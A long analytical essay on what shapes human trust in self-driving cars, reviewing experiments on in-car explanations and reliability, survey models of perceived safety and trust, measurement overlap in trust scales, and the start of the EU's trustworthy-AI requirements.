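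Robotaxi passengers do not have to watch the road, so when the car makes fewer dangerous errors, safety improves even if passengers stop paying attention. Misplaced trust can still do harm if people choose to ride in a car that is more dangerous than they think, or step into the road because they assume the car will stop.

Remote workers still check some of the car's decisions. If nearly every request for help is routine, they might become complacent like Level 2 drivers. A remote worker's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin, but it is unclear whether complacency was the cause.

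## Do explanations raise trust, and does that depend on reliability?

Explanations might raise trust in a reliable self-driving car and lower it in an unreliable one. When a car brakes hard for something its passenger has not seen, the passenger may trust it more if a voice announces that a pedestrian is crossing than if it brakes in silence. But if nobody is crossing, the same announcement may make the passenger wonder what else the software gets wrong. Many experiments have tested explanations on their own, but only a few have also varied reliability.

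### What a car can explain, and when

In *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents*, Zang and Jeon (2022) use a model that sorts the information a car can give its occupants into three levels: the system's goals and planned actions, its reasoning, and the outcome it expects. A car behind a cyclist might tell its occupants that it is slowing down, that this is because the cyclist may swerve around a parked van, and that it should be able to pass in ten seconds.

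*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) cites research on people working under time pressure. Getting all three levels of information raised their trust, but they understood the situation less well than when they got only the first and third.

A car can also show how uncertain its software's judgments are, but the evidence on whether this raises trust is mixed. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) cite experiments in which information about uncertainty increased trust, while Taylor and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can reduce trust. Both could be right, because a display that nearly always shows high confidence should affect people differently from one that often shows low confidence.

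Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that people want explanations for near-crashes and emergencies more than for ordinary driving. However, people have the least time to listen to an explanation during an emergency.

### Explanations in a car that drives well

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested what an explanation should contain. They had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked by itself in emergencies. The car would be Level 0 under SAE International's definitions, because the students did all the other driving. About a second before the car braked, the students heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", both messages in one sentence, or nothing.

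Students who heard the reason rated the car higher on a combined measure of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed (24.3, compared with 21.4 for those who did not). The difference is about 0.57 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Koo and colleagues interpret the score as trust, but a car can seem dominant without seeming trustworthy. The score also includes perceived reliability, although the car was equally reliable for everyone.

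The message also affected how the students drove. Those who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, and those who also heard why did so 1.1 times. Koo and colleagues report that the longer message made students feel worse, but under their own coding, the scores they print suggest it made students feel better.

Du and colleagues tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Each person took four drives, and in each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as slowing down for an oversized vehicle. The car gave no explanations in one drive. In the other three, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, within a second afterwards, or beforehand while also asking for permission.

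Trust ratings were significantly higher when the car gave its explanation beforehand and did not ask for permission than in any other drive. But when Du and colleagues averaged the drives with early and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation. Based on the test statistic they report, the type of drive accounted for about 13% of the variation in each person's ratings.

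Du and colleagues think timing can explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Those that found a benefit gave the explanation in advance. Körber and colleagues, who explained takeover requests only after the car had made them, found that drivers understood the requests better but did not trust the car significantly more. *Why Not Explain?*, an experiment with 101 people, also found that explanations that gave a cause helped participants understand driving events but did not directly improve their trust.

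Two features of Du and colleagues' experiment may exaggerate the benefit of early explanations. They measured predictability as one of six parts of trust, and a car that announces its actions in advance is more predictable by definition. Each type of drive also appears to have included different events, and the drive with late explanations had a truck that stopped abruptly, which may have unsettled people regardless of the explanation.

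The effect of extra information was small in a larger and more recent experiment. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine themselves in a self-driving car while looking at still images online. In the highway scenario, another car cut in dangerously close. In the suburban scenario, the self-driving car slowed down for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. All participants saw a map and the car's speed, and half also saw a full list of what the car was processing and what it recommended.

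In the highway story, people with more information trusted the car more, with an effect size of 0.17. This means that in randomly chosen pairs with one person from each group, the better-informed person would be more trusting 17 percentage points more often than less trusting. In the suburb story, information made a significant difference to trust only when the car slowed down unexpectedly, with an effect size of 0.21. The story itself mattered more, with effect sizes of up to 0.40 between people who saw the highway first and people who saw the suburb first. Extra information made almost no difference to how much of the driving people would leave to the car.

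Explanations may help most when something surprising happens, but the evidence on risk is mixed. Tanevska and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which detailed explanations produced the most trust when people thought the situation was safe and the least when they thought it was risky. Yet extra information helped when a car cut in on a highway, which is also risky.

For AI in general, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. It concludes that explanations contribute to trust but are not the main factor. The correlation is an average over many systems, so explanations could still lower trust in some of them, such as those that make the most mistakes.

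### Talking robots that are sometimes wrong

Taylor and colleagues varied explanations and reliability in the same experiment. Thirty drivers each took two seven-minute drives in a simulated Level 3 car, with a small humanoid robot that announced events and takeover requests. The robot's information was all accurate for 15 drivers, while a third of it was wrong for the other 15.

On the first drive, the robot gave its reasons with every announcement. On the second, a different robot gave only the basic announcement, and drivers could ask for more. Taylor and colleagues used this order for every driver so that drivers would know what they could ask for.

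| What they measured | Effect of accurate information | Effect of giving all reasons at once |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying takeover requests | More obedience, but only with the on-demand robot | No direct test reported |
| Time to take over | 1.54 seconds, compared with 2.45 with errors | No significant effect |
| Trust questionnaire | No significant effect | No significant effect |

"Behavioral trust" in the paper's title means obedience to takeover requests. Taylor and colleagues infer that drivers overtrusted the robot when it always gave reasons, even if a third of its information was wrong. If they are right, explanations can make trust less sensitive to reliability, although transparency is meant to make it more sensitive.

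The evidence for this is thin. Drivers obeyed 231 of 240 requests, so the result depends on nine refusals. Accuracy made a significant difference with one robot and not with the other, but showing that the robots had different effects would take a direct comparison of the two differences. The order of the robots was also fixed, so drivers in the less accurate group had already heard partly false information for a whole drive before they met the on-demand robot, and this may be why some refused.

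Obedience is also an ambiguous sign of trust, because the simulated car avoided the obstacle by itself if the driver ignored a request. A driver who left the automation on may have distrusted the robot's warning or trusted the car to manage without help.

The result for takeover time is clearer. Drivers with the less accurate robots took almost a second longer to take over, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that these drivers were checking the road first. In Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, drivers with the almost flawless system trusted it more and reacted more slowly. Drivers may react faster if they trust a car's warnings but more slowly if they trust its driving, so a single question about trust in the car could fail to separate the two kinds of trust.

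Neither accuracy nor the type of explanation had a significant effect on trust questionnaire scores, although an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Of the 30 drivers, 18 preferred the robot that gave reasons unprompted and 12 preferred the on-demand robot. Some found the extra information distracting, while others said that too little information made them anxious. Nine never asked the on-demand robot for more.

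Zang and Jeon had already run a very similar experiment at the same university, with the same robot models and the same fixed order. They analysed data from 25 drivers, whose robots were either 100% or 60% accurate. Accurate information was associated with less effort and better awareness of the surroundings. The effect of accuracy on takeover performance depended on how the robot gave its reasons. Zang and Jeon also included a trust questionnaire, but their summary of the findings mentions no effect on trust.

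In both experiments, "reliability" means the accuracy of what the robot said. Neither experiment varied how well the car drove between groups, so they can show how people respond to inaccurate explanations, but not whether good explanations would raise trust in a car that drives badly.

Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, did vary how the car drove. They showed 239 people a recording of a Level 2 car passing through ten junctions. At some junctions the car braked smoothly from more than 60 metres away, and at others it braked hard from less than 25 metres. Only some people saw boxes around the signs, cars and other objects the system had detected. Trust fell sharply after the late braking and then recovered more slowly than it had first grown.

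This design could have shown whether the boxes changed how people reacted to late braking, but Liu and colleagues do not report that comparison. They used the data to build models that predict a person's trust. The car's reliability also varied with the weather. The car that always braked smoothly drove only in sunshine, and the one that braked late at four junctions drove only in fog and snow. A box around a pedestrian also shows only what the system has detected, not why the car braked late.

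### When the driving is right and the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short simulated videos of a car that always drove correctly, and varied only the explanation it gave. In one video, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. A third also gave the wrong action, saying that the car was merging right.

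| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on it rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving, even though the driving had not changed. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if the announced action would have caused an accident. These effects are large, but they may be smaller in a real car, because each person in the study watched every scene with all three explanations and could compare them. Kaufman and colleagues did not test a version without an explanation, so they cannot say whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

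In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) asked whether a car should reveal its perception errors. They gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. One ride had vague explanations that mentioned only "vehicles", "road users" and "traffic signs". The other two had specific explanations, which exposed any mistake the software made in classifying objects. In one of these rides, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong, describing a car as a van. In the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, including describing a pedestrian as a cyclist. None of the errors affected the driving.

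| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

People were significantly more anxious in the ride with many errors than in either of the others, and felt less safe than in the ride with one error. Omeiza and colleagues did not measure trust on a scale, but one participant wrote that the errors "made me trust its judgement less". The ratings do not support the claim in their summary that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, because the ride with vague explanations scored almost the same as the ride with specific explanations and one error.

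### How an average can hide the effect

An invented example shows why it matters to vary explanations and reliability together. Suppose four groups of people rate their trust on a seven-point scale.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable car | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| Unreliable car | 3.5 | 3.1 | −0.4 |

Explanations affect trust quite a lot in both cars, but in opposite directions, so their average effect is only (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.1. A researcher who ignored reliability might therefore conclude that explanations hardly matter. When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians call it an interaction. Its size here is the difference between the two changes, 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0.

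The average also depends on which cars are in the study. If a fraction *r* of them are reliable, the average effect is:

0.6 × *r* − 0.4 × (1 − *r*) = *r* − 0.4

The effect of explanations on trust is +0.5 if 90% of the cars are reliable, zero if 40% are, and −0.3 if only 10% are. Two research teams could therefore correctly report opposite effects of the same explanations if the share of reliable cars differed between their studies.

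Interactions are hard to detect in small experiments. If each of the four groups has 15 people and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the interaction, which measures how much chance affects the estimate, is √(4 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.52. An interaction of 1.0 is just under two standard errors, so the experiment would miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 32 people per group, or 128 in total. Researchers usually need fewer people if each person tries both kinds of explanation, as in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, but then they have to account for the order in which people try them.

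Omeiza and colleagues' rides are a rough real counterpart. Their passengers could not tell from vague explanations how many errors the software made, so the vague ride can stand for both an accurate system and an inaccurate one. Switching from vague to specific explanations then raises perceived safety by 0.04 if the software classifies nearly everything correctly, and lowers it by 1.03 if half of its announcements are wrong. The interaction is 1.07, which is also the difference between the two specific rides. This is evidence that the effect of transparency on perceived safety depends on how well the software perceives the road. It is weaker evidence about cars whose mistakes show in the driving, since passengers could notice those mistakes without any explanation.

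### Should explanations lower trust in an unreliable car?

If explanations reveal that a car is unreliable and people trust it less, transparency has worked. In the invented example, explanations widen the gap in trust between the reliable and the unreliable car from 1.5 points to 2.5. This improves what Lee and See call resolution, which is how closely trust tracks differences in capability. A company that wants more passengers may see the fall in trust in the unreliable car from 3.5 to 3.1 as a failure, but a regulator should not, since even 3.1 might be too much if the car is dangerous.

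Omeiza and colleagues' experiment is a harder case, because the errors in the explanations did not affect the driving. Passengers felt less safe even though the car was just as safe. Their reaction was still sensible, because a cyclist usually moves faster than a pedestrian, and a real car that often confused the two would predict their movements badly and might eventually hit someone. The passengers could not know that the researchers had ruled this out. They also did not react to every flaw, since a single error about a van among 22 explanations made no visible difference.

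Lower trust is most useful to someone who can act on it. A Level 3 driver who learns that the software is misreading the road can put down the phone and get ready to take over. A robotaxi passenger can ask the car to stop or avoid the next ride, but may otherwise spend the trip worrying. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that remote operators and developers have more use for detailed information about errors.

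That is a good reason to send these details to operators and developers, but a weaker one for keeping passengers uninformed. With vague explanations, a company could get the same rating for perceived safety whether its software misclassified no objects or half of them. Passengers would then have to learn about the car's weaknesses from other sources, such as public crash records.

Transparency fails when explanations raise trust in a system that does not deserve it. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to real ones. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts tended to overlook errors in explanations and believed the system anyway. They expect passengers to catch more errors, because most people know enough about driving to notice when an explanation doesn't match what is happening on the road. However, an explanation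 can match what is happening on the road and still give a false reason for the car's behavior.

### Does the explanation give the real reason?

Suppose a car slows down near a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and its screen displays "slowing for pedestrian". The driving network may have reacted to a shadow on the road instead. The explanation is plausible and correct about the pedestrian, but it isn't faithful, meaning it doesn't give the real cause of the action. The passenger would probably trust the car more because of the explanation, even though the same network might later brake for a shadow on a fast road with traffic close behind.

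The experiments on trust do not test whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they give the car's actual reasons for acting. In most of the experiments, researchers wrote the explanations to fit events they had planned. Omeiza and colleagues came closer to automatic explanation, but they used a separate model that predicted the car's action from the simulator's data. Their program listed the features that had mattered most to the prediction if it was right, and used fixed rules if it was wrong. The researchers then edited the results. The listed features explain why the separate model expected the car to brake, but the car may have braked for another reason.

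Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and produces both text and a path for the car. Using one network for both doesn't guarantee that the text faithfully explains how the path was chosen. If the network produces the path first, the text played no part in the decision, though it may still describe it correctly. If the network produces the text first, the path may depend on that text, or it may depend mostly on the images.

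A network trained on human explanations, such as viewers' comments on why a driver in a recording probably braked, will produce reasons that people find plausible. However, the training does not check whether those reasons match what happens inside the network.

How passengers should interpret a wrong explanation depends on whether the car's explanations faithfully reflect how it drives. Kaufman and colleagues' participants judged the car's driving partly by its explanations. This is reasonable if the explanations are faithful, because a car that announces a cyclist when there is a pedestrian has then misclassified the pedestrian. If they are not, the driving part of the network may have recognised the pedestrian correctly, and the passenger loses trust in the car's driving when only the explanation was wrong.

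Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one thing at a time. They can erase a pedestrian from the images and see whether the car still slows down. If the model writes its reasons before it plans a path, they can replace "pedestrian crossing" with "road clear" and see whether the path changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives a pedestrian as its reason for slowing down in 1,000 scenes, and that the car still slows down in 300 of them after engineers erase the pedestrian. The explanation is then doubtful in 30% of the scenes. Some of these explanations could still be right, because a scene may contain a second good reason to slow down, such as a red light, or the edited images may look strange enough to make the car slow down.

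Passengers cannot run such tests. They can compare an explanation with what they see through the window, but only someone with access to the model can check whether it gives the actual cause of the car's action. User transparency therefore depends on developer transparency for explanations of this kind.

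## Which factors best predict trust in surveys?

An experiment can show that reliability or an explanation changes trust, but it tests only one or two properties at a time. A survey can cover many more factors, including cost, enjoyment and the maker's reputation, so it is better suited to checking whether reliability, safety and transparency contribute most to trust.

Many surveys describe the same imaginary car to every respondent. Researchers can use the answers to explain why some people trust that car more than others do, but not to estimate how much trust would rise if the car became safer.

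### How a structural equation model works

Many of these surveys use a structural equation model, which has two parts. In the measurement part, researchers ask several questions about trust, which they can't observe directly, and treat the answers as noisy signs of one hidden quantity. The structural part connects hidden quantities with arrows that the researchers choose, for example from perceived safety to trust. Software then estimates the strength of each arrow, called a path coefficient, by matching the correlations the model implies to those in the data as closely as possible.

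Researchers usually standardise these coefficients. Suppose the coefficient for the path from perceived safety to trust is 0.5, and two people differ by one standard deviation in perceived safety but are alike on the other predictors of trust. Their predicted trust would then differ by half a standard deviation.

In an invented example, trust correlates at 0.6 with perceived safety and at 0.5 with perceived ease of use, and those two correlate with each other at 0.5. Call their paths to trust *a* and *b*. Perceived safety is linked to trust directly and also through its correlation with ease of use, and the same holds the other way round:

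*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.6

0.5*a* + *b* = 0.5

The solution is *a* ≈ 0.47 and *b* ≈ 0.27. If the researchers had not asked about ease of use, the path from perceived safety would have been 0.60. The size of a path therefore depends on which other predictors the researchers include.

The researchers also chose the direction of the arrow. In a model with only two variables, the standardised path equals the correlation between them, whichever way the arrow points.

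### Does feeling safe lead to trust, or trust to feeling safe?

In an influential 2015 model, Choi and Ji found that three beliefs had a positive effect on trust in self-driving cars: system transparency (people can understand and predict what the car does), technical competence (the car performs well) and situation management (people can recover control when they want to). Trust and perceived usefulness were major determinants of people's intention to use such a car.

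This is probably the best survey support for the original claim, since transparency and something close to reliability both predict trust. But the third belief is about control, and safety appears in the model as an effect of trust, which lowers perceived risk. A factor can also have a positive effect on trust without being one of the strongest predictors.

In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) modelled perceived safety as an influence on trust, rather than the reverse. They surveyed people who drive with Level 2 assistance, recruiting them at Tesla charging stations, in online forums and among Toyota's European staff. They kept 1,137 responses, but only about 600 to 650 people answered the questions on trust and safety.

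| Path in the full model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Perceived safety to trust | 0.69 |
| Perceived safety to use | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Trust to use | 0.21 |
| Expected comfort and pleasure to use | 0.31 |

Perceived safety therefore predicted use only through trust. A driver who feels one standard deviation safer should use the system about 0.14 standard deviations more, which is the product of the two path coefficients (0.69 × 0.21).

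In the same data, the path coefficient from trust to use depended on which other predictors the model included. It was 0.69 when trust and perceived safety were the only predictors, and fell to 0.21 after Nordhoff and colleagues added expected comfort and pleasure, the car's reminders to the driver, and activities other than driving.

The correlation between drivers' scores for perceived safety and trust was 0.45, compared with 0.69 in the structural equation model. The model's figure is higher partly because it corrects for inconsistent answers. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' consistency scores, here 0.70 and 0.81. This raises the correlation to 0.60, which accounts for more than half of the gap. Anyone who compares the 0.69 with an uncorrected correlation from another survey will overrate perceived safety.

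*Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers …* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023) analysed responses from 628 regular users with newer cars in the same survey. Drivers trusted the system more if they thought it detected lane markings well (0.38) and accelerated and braked smoothly (0.33). Age, gender and education made no significant difference to trust. Because these drivers had long experience of their cars, the results are useful evidence that perceived reliability is associated with trust.

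The study has two weaknesses. One of its three trust questions asked whether drivers trusted the car to stay centred in its lane, which is close to asking whether it detects lane markings. The model also fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index, which measures how much better a model fits the data than one that treats all the variables as unrelated, was 0.83, below the researchers' own threshold of 0.90.

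This kind of evidence cannot show whether the causal direction in Choi and Ji's model or the reverse is correct. Nordhoff and colleagues ask whether trusting the car makes drivers feel safe or feeling safe makes them trust it, and say that a single survey cannot prove either. Pan and colleagues had the same problem in 2026 with trust and the sense of being able to manage the car. Their main model placed this sense before trust, but alternative analyses could not establish which comes first.

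### A correlation study with impossible numbers

*Exploring Interrelationships Among Factors Influencing Consumer Trust in AI-Driven Vehicles* (Mali, Shinde and Waghulkar, 2024) reports the strongest correlation between perceived safety and trust, but the study deserves little weight. The researchers surveyed 389 people familiar with AI features in cars. They report a correlation of 0.777 between consumer trust and feeling safe while using those features, and conclude that perceived safety strongly influences trust.

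Their tables are inconsistent. The correlation of 0.777 appears as −0.777 in the mirror-image cell, and the correlation between trust and the accuracy of the AI's decisions is 0.651 in one place and 0.551 in another. The p-values are wrong too. A p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this strong if there were no real correlation. With 389 people, a correlation of 0.006 should have a p-value of about 0.91, but the table gives 0.089. A correlation of 0.659 should have a p-value far below 0.001, but the table gives 0.049.

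Some of the correlations cannot be true together. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that a factor accounts for by itself. The sense of safety would account for 60%, trust in the AI's real-time decisions for 43%, and the effectiveness of safety features for 21%. These add up to about 125%, or 107% after allowing for a small overlap between the factors, but no set of factors can account for more than 100% of the variation.

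The study's design would be flawed even if its arithmetic were correct. One of the five measures of "perceived safety" is trust in the AI's driving decisions, so the study partly correlates trust with itself. Mali and colleagues also set out to test perceived data security but report no correlations for it.

### What predicted trust among young adults

Kaufman and colleagues made the broadest comparison, in a survey separate from their experiment with wrong explanations. They asked 1,457 young adults about topics ranging from personality and driving style to trust in government, and kept 130 factors. They then divided people into high-trust and low-trust groups and trained several machine-learning models to predict each person's group. The best model's accuracy, averaged across the two groups, was 85.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

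The researchers ranked the factors using SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides each prediction among the factors behind it. Suppose a model gives the average person a 50% chance of high trust. One student has a favourable view of the cars' overall risks and benefits, which alone would raise her chance to 80%. She also expects the cars to reduce crashes, which alone would raise it to 70%. Together they raise it to 85%. Her overall view adds 30 points if it is counted first and 15 if it is counted second, so its contribution is the average, 22.5 points. Her expectation about crashes adds 20 or 5, so its contribution is 12.5 points. A factor's rank depends on the average size of its contributions across everyone.

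| Rank | Factor | Closest of the three properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall judgement of risks and benefits | Safety, in part |
| 2 | Expecting the cars to reduce crashes | Safety |
| 3 | Expecting the car to be easy to use | None |
| 4 | Expecting driving to be more fun | None |
| 5 | Fear of losing control | None |
| 6 | Fear of not understanding the car's decisions | User transparency |
| 7 | Belief that the cars are practically feasible | None |
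| 8 | Trust in technology companies | None |
| 9 | Concern about equipment and system failures | Reliability |

Safety, transparency and reliability all have counterparts in the top nine of 130 factors, but they are not the top three. Ease of use and fun, which Larsson and Jönelid's triangle does not include, both ranked above understanding and system failure. Data privacy, which came second in Rothenberger and colleagues' ranking of ethical guidelines, did not reach the top 20.

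The factors match the three properties only loosely. Someone may fear not understanding a car because they doubt their own ability, however much explanation the car provides. The ranking may also understate the importance of safety, because people presumably think about crashes when they weigh the overall risks and benefits. The specific belief then appears less predictive than it would alone, as with the student's expectation about crashes.

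Kaufman and colleagues also retrained the model without some of the factors.

| Factors in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 85.8% |
| Only risks and benefits | 84.6% |
| All except risks and benefits | 73.8% |

Risks and benefits alone predict trust almost as well as all the factors together. But the other factors alone reach 73.8% accuracy, which is two-thirds of the full model's improvement over guessing. The two sets must therefore contain much of the same information. Among these other factors, trust in technology companies was the strongest predictor, followed by trust in carmakers. This agrees with Hengstler and colleagues' case studies, in which trust in a technology and trust in the firm behind it supported each other.

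A similar comparison could test the original claim directly. One model would use only the questions about reliability, safety and transparency, and another would use all the other questions. If the claim is right, the first model should be more accurate. Kaufman and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their group of risks and benefits mixes the three properties with fun, fuel economy, cost and hacking.

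The exact figures warrant caution. The sample was 74% female with an average age of 20.7, and most participants were students at one American university. The researchers also appear to have used everyone's trust scores to choose the 130 factors before they split the data for testing, which can make a model look more accurate than it would be for new people. And before being asked whether the cars are safe, participants read in the survey's introduction that they carry a passenger "from one location to another safely", which may have influenced their answers.

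Ayoub, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles*, had already used a similar method on a wider range of ages. They analysed 1,054 Americans' answers to 23 questions, including whether respondents would let a child under five ride alone in a self-driving car. Kaufman and colleagues report that overall risk and overall benefit ranked highest there too. No question covered transparency or how often the cars fail, so the study could not rank either factor.

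### When the trust score contains the predictor

Kaufman and colleagues calculated trust from ten statements, four of which were about reliability or safety. One said that self-driving cars are more dependable than human drivers, two that they would be dangerous (to the respondent or to other people), and one that the respondent would feel safe in such a car. These beliefs could not appear in the ranking of predictors because they were already part of the trust score. Any predictor that resembles them, such as expecting fewer crashes, correlates with trust partly because of that resemblance.

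The overlap can be worse in a short scale. Huang (2023), in *Psychological factors affecting potential users' intention to use autonomous vehicles*, measured trust with three statements based on Choi and Ji's: a driverless car is dependable, it is reliable, and "overall, I can trust a driverless car". Huang used the scale to predict whether 232 Chinese students intended to use such cars. The overlap with reliability does no harm there, but it would if someone used perceived reliability to predict the trust score. If Choi and Ji's own questions were similar, their finding about technical competence partly reflects that people who think a car performs well also call it reliable.

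Suppose a trust score *T* is the sum of three answers: *X*, which is about reliability, and *A* and *B*, which are about something else. All three have the same variance, *v*, and none is correlated with the others. A researcher then uses *X* to predict *T*. The covariance of *X* with *T* is just the variance of *X*, because *A* and *B* add nothing to it. The variance of *T* is 3*v*. So:

correlation = *v* ÷ (√*v* × √(3*v*)) = 1 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.58

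In this example, reliability is unrelated to the rest of trust. But many researchers would call 0.58 a strong result, and a large sample would make it highly statistically significant.

Answers to real trust scales do correlate with one another, which changes how much the overlap matters. If every pair of answers has the same correlation, *r*, then *X* correlates with the full score at √((1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3). A fairer test leaves *X* out of the score and correlates it with *A* + *B*.

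| Correlation between each pair of answers | *X* with the full score | *X* with the other two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The last row is close to Huang's scale, whose consistency score of 0.906 implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between its items. Leaving "reliable" out of the trust score would lower its correlation with that score only from 0.92 to 0.81, so most of the correlation does not come from the item being part of the score. The students gave nearly the same answer whether the question was about reliability, dependability or trust. Either they believe that reliable cars deserve trust, or they did not see much difference between the questions.

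Combining many surveys in a meta-analysis would not remove this problem. If most of them use overlapping questions, pooling them gives a more precise but still inflated estimate. Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis avoids some of this problem because it concerns explainability, but it covers AI in general and does not compare explainability with reliability or safety in cars.

### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

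Some philosophers argue that only people can deserve trust and that machines can at most be reliable. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested whether this distinction affects ordinary users. They gave 478 people online a short set of guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three stories about AI that helps with route planning, parking or steering. The stories were identical except for the label.

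The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, how accountable they held it or how confident they would feel driving with it. It also had no significant effect on general trust, perceived competence or the intention to use the technology. But people who read "trustworthy" agreed more that the technology would be easy to learn and that it cares about human well-being.

The result for ease of learning (p = 0.048) may be chance. If the label had no effect, eight independent questions would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. The result for well-being is stronger (p = 0.003). But participants had just read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, and Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that participants may have been repeating this.

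These results are what one would expect if people treat "reliable" and "trustworthy" as near-synonyms, at least for driver assistance, or if labels hardly affect anyone's opinion of a technology. A group that read neither word could have shown whether labels matter at all. The results also don't rule out a moderate effect on general trust. The 95% confidence interval for the "trustworthy" label runs from 20% lower to 55% higher odds of a higher rating.

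Dorsch and Deroy recommend that companies use the word "reliable" rather than "trustworthy", since they lose nothing by doing so and engineers can measure reliability. That is sensible advice for advertising. The experiment also suggests that a survey asking about both reliability and trustworthiness may measure the same opinion twice.

### How researchers reply

A trust scale can reasonably ask about dependability, because believing that a car is dependable is arguably part of trusting it. Kaufman and colleagues also argue that people are bad at putting trust into words and that several questions capture it better than one. But if the belief is part of trust, the correlation between the two cannot also be evidence that one causes the other. Ayoub and colleagues' survey measured trust with a single question that mentioned neither dependability nor safety, and risk and benefit were still the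 strongest predictors. Overlap between the trust measure and the predictors therefore cannot fully explain their high rank.

Researchers also check for overlap statistically, often by comparing the correlation between two concepts with how well each concept accounts for the answers to its own questions. If the correlation is higher, the questions may not be measuring two separate things. Huang's scales pass this check, but Huang did not measure perceived reliability separately, so the check could not reveal its overlap with trust.

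Nordhoff and colleagues' 2021 survey also passes this test, because they compared the plain correlation between perceived safety and trust, 0.45, with a limit of 0.64 for trust. Their model estimates the relationship at 0.69. Perceived safety appears to be the only predictor of trust in that model. If so, 0.69 is also the correlation between the two concepts once answering errors are removed, and it is above the limit. They acknowledge in their discussion that respondents may attach a similar meaning to safety and trust.

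Another check is for a general habit of answering, such as agreeing with everything favourable. Huang tested whether a single factor accounted for more than half of the variation in all the answers. It accounted for 39.5%, which counts as a pass. But the test is lenient, because a shared habit could account for a good part of many correlations without accounting for half of the variation.

### Opinions about a car nobody has ridden in

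Kaufman and colleagues included people who had never ridden in a self-driving car, and say that this range of familiarity reflects the real population. That is fair if the aim is to describe public opinion. Ayoub and colleagues assumed people had so little experience with self-driving cars that they asked how people feel when driving a car themselves. Of Huang's 232 students, 158 had no driving experience.

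When people who have never been in a self-driving car rate its reliability, its safety and their trust in it, all three ratings may come from the same news story or from a general dislike of technology. The ratings would then correlate even if they were all wrong. Having ridden in a self-driving car came only 20th in Kaufman and colleagues' ranking, but if few of the students had done so, this factor could not have improved many predictions, even if a ride greatly changes a person's trust.

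Surveys of experienced users avoid part of this problem because their answers rest on real trips. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of Tesla drivers, found that those whose cars had behaved unexpectedly trusted Autopilot less. Trust also rose over time, both for these drivers and for the others. However, the survey concerns driver assistance rather than full self-driving, and owners who lost all trust in Autopilot may have stopped using it or sold the car before the survey.

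Nordhoff and colleagues recommend following the same people over time and recording their behavior as well as their answers, for example how often they take over and where they look. For robotaxis, researchers could question people before their first ride and again after their tenth, then compare the answers with the company's record of each ride. The trust questions would have to leave out the words "reliable", "dependable" and "safe".

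## What else do experts and regulators require of a trustworthy self-driving car?

A survey can rank only the factors that its questions cover. Expert groups and lawmakers usually name more than three things that a car and its maker should have to provide before anyone relies on them.

The main European list comes from a group of experts who advised the European Commission on AI. They published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019 and a checklist for applying them in 2020. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) adapted both to self-driving cars in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Their checklist has 70 criteria.

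| Requirement | Criteria | Example for a self-driving car | Which of the three it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 11 | Passengers can make the car stop | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | 22 | The car resists attacks and has a fallback if something fails | Reliability and safety |
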